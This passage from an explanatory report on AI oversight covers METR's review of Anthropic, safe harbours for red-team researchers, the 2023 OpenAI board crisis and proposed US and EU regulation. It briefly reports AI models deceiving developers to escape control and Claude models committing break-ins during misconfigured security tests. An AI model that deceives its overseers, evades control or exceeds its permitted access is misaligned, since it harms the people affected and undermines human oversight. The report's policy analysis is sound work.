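A critical report is equally informative from either evaluator, because the dependent one suppresses true and false alarms in the same proportion. After a favourable report, the remaining risk is almost three times as high if the evaluator is dependent. On this reasoning, people who suspect METR of leniency should still give full weight to its criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but less weight to its agreement that the risk was low. They need not dismiss that agreement entirely, because METR based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which others can partly check by testing the models Anthropic has released.

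Evaluators' closeness to the companies also has benefits. People who know how AI companies work are more likely to notice a weak argument, just as reactor managers made good inspectors for the nuclear industry's own institute. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. But a company that can choose its evaluator can choose a friendly one. No one compelled a review of the August report, either. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review but had not.

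### Safe harbours for independent researchers

Many researchers test AI models through ordinary accounts, without any agreement with the developer. Their work can look exactly like an attack, because a researcher and a criminal may both ask a model for forbidden things to see whether it complies. Companies can suspend the researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could closely reproduce frames from films.

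Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed two protections. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who disclose their findings responsibly. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for such research. To keep attackers from claiming these protections, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 300 researchers and others signed a letter in support.

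The vetting gives a company information that it cannot get from the prompts alone. It also takes the choice of researchers away from the company, which might otherwise admit only friendly ones. The Federal Aviation Administration's protection for pilots similarly sets conditions in advance and does not cover deliberate harm.

Companies had only partly adopted the proposal by 2026. Several already promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, and OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The promise appears in a passage about evaluators who get access from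 companies, so it may not protect a student with an ordinary account. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, offered its customers standard safe-harbour terms for AI research.

Even full adoption would protect only researchers who study what the public can use. They could not have seen the examples that Anthropic left out of its public Risk Report unless someone inside the company had shown them.

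### The four questions

The motives for most of the restrictions were unclear, but METR's security incidents make it more credible that companies limited access for security reasons. The contract that kept Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role is harder to excuse, because naming a funder would not have revealed any technical secrets.

METR read the internal report and said that the examples Anthropic withheld made the monitoring look weaker, but it made no claim about the company's motives. Anthropic also had a chance to correct factual mistakes before publication. Gyges suggested that METR commission a review of its conflicts of interest, but called METR complicit in a lie without waiting for one. In the FrontierMath dispute, critics raised the matter publicly and Epoch answered within days. This was a reasonable check, but it came too late for the mathematicians.

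METR and Anthropic did not fall into a hostile attribution spiral. METR criticised Anthropic's reports in March and May. Anthropic planned revisions to both, and in October it gave METR more access. But in November Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, which gave outside critics who already doubted METR's independence another reason for doubt. METR could not use the redacted evidence to answer them.

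OpenAI did have an undisclosed relationship with Epoch, as suspected, but it remains unproven that OpenAI trained on the problems. The strongest form of the charge that METR is too lenient has not held up, because METR has repeatedly published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The weaker charge, that METR would hesitate to call a model too dangerous if doing so might end its access, is still unresolved.

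## OpenAI's board and safety staff, 2023 to 2026

Unlike an outside evaluator such as METR, which can criticise an AI company but not replace its managers, OpenAI's board could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could remove him if it thought he was failing the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It fired him on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

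### How the directors built their case

Two of the board's six members, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, ran the company. A third, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI.

The directors' distrust of Altman had built up slowly. Toner said in a 2024 interview that he had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Toner said Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" each time they raised a concern, until they no longer believed anything he told them.

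In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that angered Altman by portraying Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She says he then lied to other directors to get her off the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical check of her claims, quotes a *New York Times* report that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, a claim McCauley called "absolutely false". Altman has said only that he disagrees significantly with Toner's recollection.

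Sutskever, like Altman, objected to the paper. In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He had supported removing Toner at one point. But he had also been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

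That autumn the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

The belief that Altman could explain anything away made the suspicion hard to test. It meant that there was no point in asking him, and that a good explanation counted for no more than a bad one. But an honest chief executive would also have had innocuous explanations. The directors could still have questioned the other people named in the memo, or suspended Altman while a law firm investigated.

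Sutskever checked very little himself. Most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also repeated her claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, without asking either man or the executive who had told Murati about Altman's departure. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people involved, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". Dozens of screenshots from one colleague are weaker evidence than the same number from people who complained independently. However, the directors also had their own experience of Altman to compare with the memo.

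### A weekend without reasons

In its announcement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no example. Altman testified that the board told him little more, according to Quartz (2026).

Brockman resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were also leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If so, employees were getting a detailed story from the people the board had removed while the board told them almost nothing.

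Some outsiders guessed that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors, which Toner later denied. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, testified that he had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and his staff if necessary (Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*). More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft.

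An invented case shows why a reasonable employee might have turned against the board. On Friday she thinks the board probably has solid evidence, but she allows that the evidence may be thin or that the board may have a hidden motive, such as helping a rival. By Monday the board still hasn't given an example.

| What the board has | Her belief on Friday | Chance it would stay silent | Her belief on Monday |
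|---|---|---|---|
| Solid evidence | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Thin evidence | 30% | 60% | 47% |
| A hidden motive | 10% | 80% | 21% |

Her reasoning is sound as long as boards with solid evidence usually share some of it. If the board's lawyers had told it to give no details, a board with solid evidence would stay silent as often as one with thin evidence, say 60% of the time, and her confidence in it would fall only from 60% to 58%. Witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice for the way the board fired Altman, but *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) cites experts who were more inclined to blame poor governance. Employees could not have known what the lawyers had said.

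Murati could have said more about the board's reasons for removing Altman, since she had supplied much of the evidence herself. The board had made her interim chief executive, and she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". But she publicly supported Altman and was the first to sign the employees' letter, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati instead testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at risk of falling apart (Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

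When the directors did speak, they could make things worse. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. This is defensible for a charity that exists to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company, but it would have sounded like indifference or malice to people about to lose their jobs and shares. Toner in turn felt threatened, and said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, 2023).

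That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and did not know which side had approached the other first. The other directors were more open to it, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. The talks that Sutskever described came after the firing, when a board facing mass resignations had an obvious reason to look for a partner. An employee who already suspected a hidden motive would still have taken them as proof of it.

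Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Within days he signed their petition, and he later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

### What the later record supports

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, said the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman. The new board's chair, Bret Taylor, said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop (2024)). But the summary also said the old board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. It added that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether his conduct could have justified it.

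The new board, which had already decided to keep Altman, did not publish the full report. Readers had to trust the board, much as employees had been expected to trust the one that fired him. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair.

At the trial in the spring of 2026, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo described what seems to be the same episode, but he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

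WilmerHale found that worries about product safety did not cause the firing. This is compatible with Murati's testimony, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive over what he says about a safety review without believing the model is dangerous.

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board". The current evidence on the main suspicions is as follows.

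| Suspicion | Evidence for it | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Altman kept the board in the dark | He did not tell it in advance about ChatGPT's launch, and Zilis says the whole board objected | Whether he meant to; he says it was a low-key release of technology that was already available |
| Altman told colleagues contradictory things | Sworn testimony from Murati and Sutskever | Whether he was lying or avoiding conflict |
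| Altman lied to get Toner off the board | Toner's account and anonymous sources in newspapers | Altman rejects her account |
| A dangerous breakthrough frightened the board | None; Toner and WilmerHale both contradict it | Little |
| The board was helping a rival | Brief merger talks after the firing | Whether there was any earlier contact |

The verdict settled none of this, because the jury rejected Musk's suit as filed too late and did not consider its merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains.

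### The safety staff leave

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new superalignment team. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was trying to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that management would not give his team the resources it had promised.

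Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Brockman thanked Leike and defended OpenAI's overall strategy. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Sutskever left the same month but gave a different reason. He later testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

The promise of a fifth of the computing power over four years was vague enough for both sides to feel wronged. It did not require a fifth in the first year, so a manager could think the company was merely behind schedule. A researcher whose experiments were waiting for chips would more naturally conclude that the company had never meant to keep it. A published schedule with quarterly figures would have shown who was right.

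#### The exit agreements

Few others who left that spring explained why. Vox then reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and that they could lose the shares they had already earned if they broke it. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had signed only to keep his shares and that the agreement forbade him even to disclose its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, said he had given up his shares to remain free to speak.

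Managers may have considered the clause routine, since American companies often ask departing staff not to criticise them, usually in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI's version was unusual because it put at risk pay that staff had already earned, and because it was secret. It also applied to people whose job had been to look for dangers, so it was natural to suspect that the company had something dangerous to hide.

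The clause also meant that OpenAI could no longer point to former employees' public silence as a sign that all was well, because frightened people who had signed it would be as quiet as contented ones.

Altman confirmed that the provision existed. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed, adding, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Documents that Vox published a few days later made his claim not to have known harder to accept. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, which gave it broad powers to cancel or restrict the shares of people who left. Jason Kwon, the executive who later defended OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, had signed exit letters that stated the threat explicitly.

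Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. It is much less plausible that nobody in senior management knew. OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises.

#### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI and six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection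 was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and mentioned the anonymous hotline its board had set up in March after the WilmerHale review. But the hotline belonged to the company, which many signatories distrusted. The letter's request for an independent body did not require anyone to decide whether OpenAI's managers were honest. Someone neutral could correct an employee's mistaken suspicions, and employees whose suspicions were right would not have to rely on the managers.

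### Safety oversight since then

OpenAI went on dissolving safety teams. In late 2024 it told Rosie Campbell that it was closing her team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The company let the team's members look for other jobs there, but she saw none in which she could continue the work she cared about. She testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and that the new directors had less experience of safety than their predecessors. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam had publicly criticised the company's subpoenas four months earlier, but OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation.

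A company may close a safety team so that its researchers can work alongside the engineers who build its products, where they could have more influence, or because it wants fewer people who can object. The announcement looks the same in both cases, so an observer would have to find out what the researchers did next and whether anyone still had the authority to delay a release.

In 2024 OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee that can, on paper, halt a release. Altman was a member at first but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI became a more conventional company in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would stay under the nonprofit and have that power. The restructuring gave the nonprofit 26% of the business, according to Luciano-Adams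 (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

The old board also had strong formal powers. Luciano-Adams quotes a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. A committee that stopped an important product might face the same revolt from staff and investors, and would need to explain its decision much better than the directors explained theirs in 2023.

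#### A resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were not "acting responsibly" and were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his warning drew 142 million views on X and prompted several members of Congress to call for regulation.

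The most prominent reply came from a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that Coxon was correct about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and conceded that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he believed that Anthropic was trying its best. He and Coxon largely agreed about the risk but disagreed about whether a company that knew of it could responsibly continue.

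The exchange between Coxon and Hubinger was healthier than anything at OpenAI in 2023. Coxon stated his reasons in public, and Hubinger accepted the part he thought was true without attacking Coxon's motives. Neither needed secret documents to make his case. Outsiders were less charitable, and Axios notes that critics see such warnings from AI companies as hypocrisy or marketing.

Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His worry was close to Leike's, although he had sided against the board in 2023, reportedly quitting when it fired Altman.

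### Misreading, commercial pressure or good judgement?

People who think the 2023 crisis was a misreading that escalated can point to how little the directors checked and how badly they predicted the staff's reaction. Some of Altman's acts also had ordinary explanations. If ChatGPT had attracted as few users as OpenAI's employees expected, hardly anyone would have minded that the board heard about it late. The sinister attribution error, which Kramer described, could explain why the directors came to see a series of small omissions as deliberate.

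Toner and McCauley have emphasised commercial pressure, writing in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Employees' shares and Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment help to explain why the board lost, but they explain less about why it acted. WilmerHale found no dispute over safety or the pace of development behind the firing, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". Commercial pressure explains the departures of 2024 much better, because Leike and Campbell complained about resources and priorities.

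The case that suspicion of Altman was warranted has become stronger since 2023. Murati and Sutskever had both worked closely with him, and both accused him under oath of deception. Murati had no obvious reason to exaggerate in the board's favour, since she also condemned how it had fired him. But she and Sutskever had long compared notes, so their accounts are not fully independent, and Altman denies any intent to deceive.

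### The four questions

Most of the acts that made the board lose trust in Altman were ambiguous on their own. A false claim that lawyers had approved skipping a safety review would be an exception if he knew it was false. The exit clause was also clearer than most of the acts in these disputes, because the threat was in writing.

The directors acted on their worst suspicions before checking them. They believed the need for secrecy left them no choice, but WilmerHale later interviewed the people involved in about three months. Employees did not thoroughly check their worst suspicions about the board either, although they had asked for reasons and had only a few days to decide. Vox's reporters did better in 2024 because they obtained the exit documents and did not have to guess at the company's motives.

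Each side's response fed the other's suspicion. Toner's paper led Altman to campaign against her, which helped persuade the directors that they could not trust him, so they prepared in secret to fire him. That secrecy then made the firing look like a coup. This was a hostile attribution spiral, although the suspicion was at least partly warranted. The directors may have been right about Altman and still have lost because they gave employees no way to judge that for themselves.

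Later evidence has supported the directors' complaint that Altman left them poorly informed, but not every accusation of lying. It has given little support to the belief that the directors were plotting for a rival. In 2024 the documents confirmed that OpenAI had threatened former employees with the loss of their shares to keep them quiet, whatever Altman knew about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they are racing, so whether they are being reckless, as Coxon charged, depends on how dangerous the race is and not on anyone's hidden motives.

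## Designs for AI oversight that is both cooperative and independent

OpenAI's directors could fire Sam Altman in 2023, but no rule required them to hear him first or tell employees their reasons. The Commerce Department did not have to explain itself to Anthropic in June 2026 either. METR, by contrast, can give its reasons but cannot make a company act on them. Six designs address these problems. Some are already law in California or the European Union, and three proposals in the US Congress combine several of them.

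### Notice, reasons and appeal

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. That first version would have let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The term roughly means a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

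The secretary first tells the developer about the danger and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The secretary can then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

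Under these rules, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have shut down Anthropic's Fable on the evening of 12 June. But he would have had to state whether he feared Amazon's jailbreak, Chinese access or something else, so Anthropic would have known which danger to address. Without a written finding, the order would have lapsed on 27 July. Anthropic had found that weaker public models could do the same things, so it could also have argued that help with a cyberattack counts under the act only if it is "not otherwise publicly available".

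A company that knows what it is accused of has less reason to guess at the overseer's motives, and an overseer that must write down its suspicion is more likely to notice when it has little evidence for it. But officials could avoid the procedure by citing a different danger. The act would have made the procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence under export-control law.

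Companies could capture the procedure by influencing its thresholds. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The official in charge could raise these thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

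### Incident reports without penalties

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office does not impose fines, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary.

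NASA's reporting system for pilots shares some of these features but also protects the people who report. SB 53 does not waive any penalty for a developer that comes forward, and the office may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government.

SB 53 also covers few near misses. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins that Claude models committed during misconfigured security tests would probably not have qualified unless someone had been hurt.

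The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader, since the summary lists theft of weights and loss of control without requiring an injury. But its reports would go to people with much more power over the company.

| | NASA's pilot reports | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives them | A research agency | An emergency-services office | The Commerce official who writes the rules, and state attorneys general who opt in |
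| Can a recipient punish the sender? | No | No, but it can pass reports on | Yes, attorneys general can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Does reporting reduce the penalty? | Yes, on conditions | No | The summary lists no such protection |
| Are near misses included? | Yes | Few | Some |

In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send a first report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of serious harm to health. These deadlines help officials respond to harm, but they don't encourage a company to admit a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

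A closer copy of NASA's system would work alongside mandatory reports. An engineer would report a near miss to a separate office within, say, ten days, and the office would remove the names and warn other developers. The regulator could not use the report as evidence, but it could still act on what it learned elsewhere. Deliberate violations and serious harm would get no protection. This would reduce the fear that an admission will lead to a penalty, which is one of the main reasons honest companies stay as quiet as deceptive ones.

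Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among many, but only a few companies build the largest models, and an expert could often guess which one a report described. Engineers would therefore depend mainly on the ban on using reports for enforcement. A company could abuse that ban by reporting every violation it expected officials to discover. The FAA in effect lets a pilot use its waiver only once every five years. A similar rule would limit this abuse, but it would have to be looser for a company with thousands of engineers. The office would also rely on developers' goodwill to receive reports, so it might hesitate to issue a warning that embarrassed one of them.

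### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

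Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter, except those the report accuses. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

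This gives an overseer a way to check its worst interpretation with someone who knows the facts. It also makes employees' silence more informative than it was under OpenAI's exit agreements. If employees can safely go to the attorney general and none do, the overseer has some reason to be reassured.

The protection is narrow, however. An engineer outside the safety team may not be covered, even if she is the first to see a problem, and a company can influence who is covered through the way it writes job descriptions. The act protects reports to officials and managers but not public statements, such as the one Jacob Coxon made when he left Anthropic. The company also runs the internal channel, so its lawyers could use it to learn about complaints early and prepare a defence.

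Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. They could complain to the Labor Department about retaliation and go to federal court if the department took too long to decide. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would also ban retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Seven weeks later, they turned the draft's core rules on frontier AI into the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July summary of that act lists no section on whistleblowers.

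### Graduated sanctions in Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an enforcement pyramid for AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office may invite a company to a "structured dialogue" before asking it for documents. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then request changes. If the company offers commitments to address a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

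The code of practice belongs at the bottom of the pyramid. A company that signs it can follow the code to show that it meets the law's requirements, while companies that don't sign have to show this another way. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Before it imposes one, it has to give the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer.

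If the AI Office mistakes a hasty document for a deceptive one but starts by asking about it in a meeting, the company may at first lose only an afternoon. The company then has less reason to retaliate, and the office can correct its error without embarrassment. Asking first also makes later suspicion better founded, because an honest company will usually find it easier than a deceptive one to answer a precise question.

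A company could exploit this patience by making a new promise at every meeting. FirstEnergy gained time at Davis-Besse in much the same way. Binding commitments help only if they have deadlines and somebody checks them. Much of the dialogue also takes place in private, so outsiders may be unable to tell patience from capture. The Commission has had its full powers for only a few months, so it is too early to know whether it will use the severe ones.

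American proposals have fewer steps. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it applies to. The July FRONTIER Act capped penalties at $1 million a day for ordinary violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, so a company that ignored a 45-day suspension could owe $450 million for a single violation.

### Government evaluators inside companies

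The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

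An evaluator who works in the company's building can look at test results herself, so she does not have to interpret a refusal to send documents. She can also ask the engineer who ran a test what an odd figure means before it leads to a written accusation. But a company that fears leaks may feel more threatened by a permanent visitor than by occasional requests, so the arrangement needs clear rules on what evaluators may take out of the building and whom they may tell about what they see.

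Closeness also makes it easier for a company to win an evaluator over. Rotating evaluators limits this but loses expertise. An evaluator who needs four months to learn how a company works would spend a third of a one-year posting learning, but only a ninth of a three-year one. If a team of six served three-year terms and two members were replaced each year, four of the six would always have at least a year's experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar compromise by limiting how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant.

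Limits on later employment are a harder choice, because an AI evaluator may be strongly tempted by far higher pay at a developer, but a long ban would discourage good candidates from becoming evaluators. American law bars some senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave government, from working for a bank they examined. The Australian nursing-home research gives only modest support to such bans, since inspectors' career ties explained little about how toughly they enforced the standards. A short ban on working for a company they evaluated, combined with a public record of evaluators' later jobs, would lose less expertise than a ban on the whole industry. When the sponsors of the SAFE AI outline announced it, they emphasised penalties, emergency powers and room for state laws, and did not mention rotation or later employment (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer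 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Government evaluators also need protection from their own government. The draft would give important powers to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by the time the draft came out. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office. CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is political control rather than regulatory capture, because the industry need not have caused it. A developer that the White House had already called "radical left" would have reason to doubt that such evaluators came only to test its models.

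LawAI explains that the earlier draft of the Great American AI Act would have moved the centre out of the standards institute that houses it and authorised $100 million a year for it. Stable funding would help the centre keep good staff, but the centre would also need a director the president could not easily replace.

### Licensed private auditors

The July FRONTIER Act instead relied on private firms called independent verification organisations, which a Commerce Department official would license. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one to assess its safety measures continuously, and the auditor could see unredacted records at any time. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Developers in the next tier would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety plan.

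A licence addresses METR's main weakness, that a developer can end the relationship. The developer could still dismiss a particular auditor, but the law would require it to hire another. A favourable report would also be more believable, because the auditor would have less to lose by publishing a critical one.

The developer would still choose the auditor. Anthropic's leaked bill let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator could still hope that a good report would win it another contract the next year.

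An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are chosen and paid can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants, about half of which received auditors chosen at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

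The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund AI evaluators. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and it could assign qualified auditors at random. If only a few auditors qualified, though, a company would soon be assigned the same ones again, and each auditor would know that the company might later employ them.

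The body that grants licences could also be captured. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. An administration could refuse to license these evaluators because it dislikes the movement, or license only them because it is close to the movement. Written criteria and a right to appeal would make either kind of favouritism easier to spot.

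Auditors also need a standard to apply. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors could disagree widely about both quantities, and the company would know much more about the benefits than they would. Without waiting for Congress to settle the standard, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Hashim and colleagues report.

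### The three federal proposals

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, a day after the SAFE AI draft came out. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table combines the comparison by Hashim and colleagues with details from the summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

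| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Is approval needed before release? | No general licence | Yes | Models must meet government standards, and the secretary can block them |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Conditions for a licence | Yes |
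| Emergency orders | 45 days, then 90 days with a written finding (July version) | Government can block dangerous models | Power to halt models almost immediately after the law passes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force (the July version would have overridden some) | Stay in force | Stay in force |

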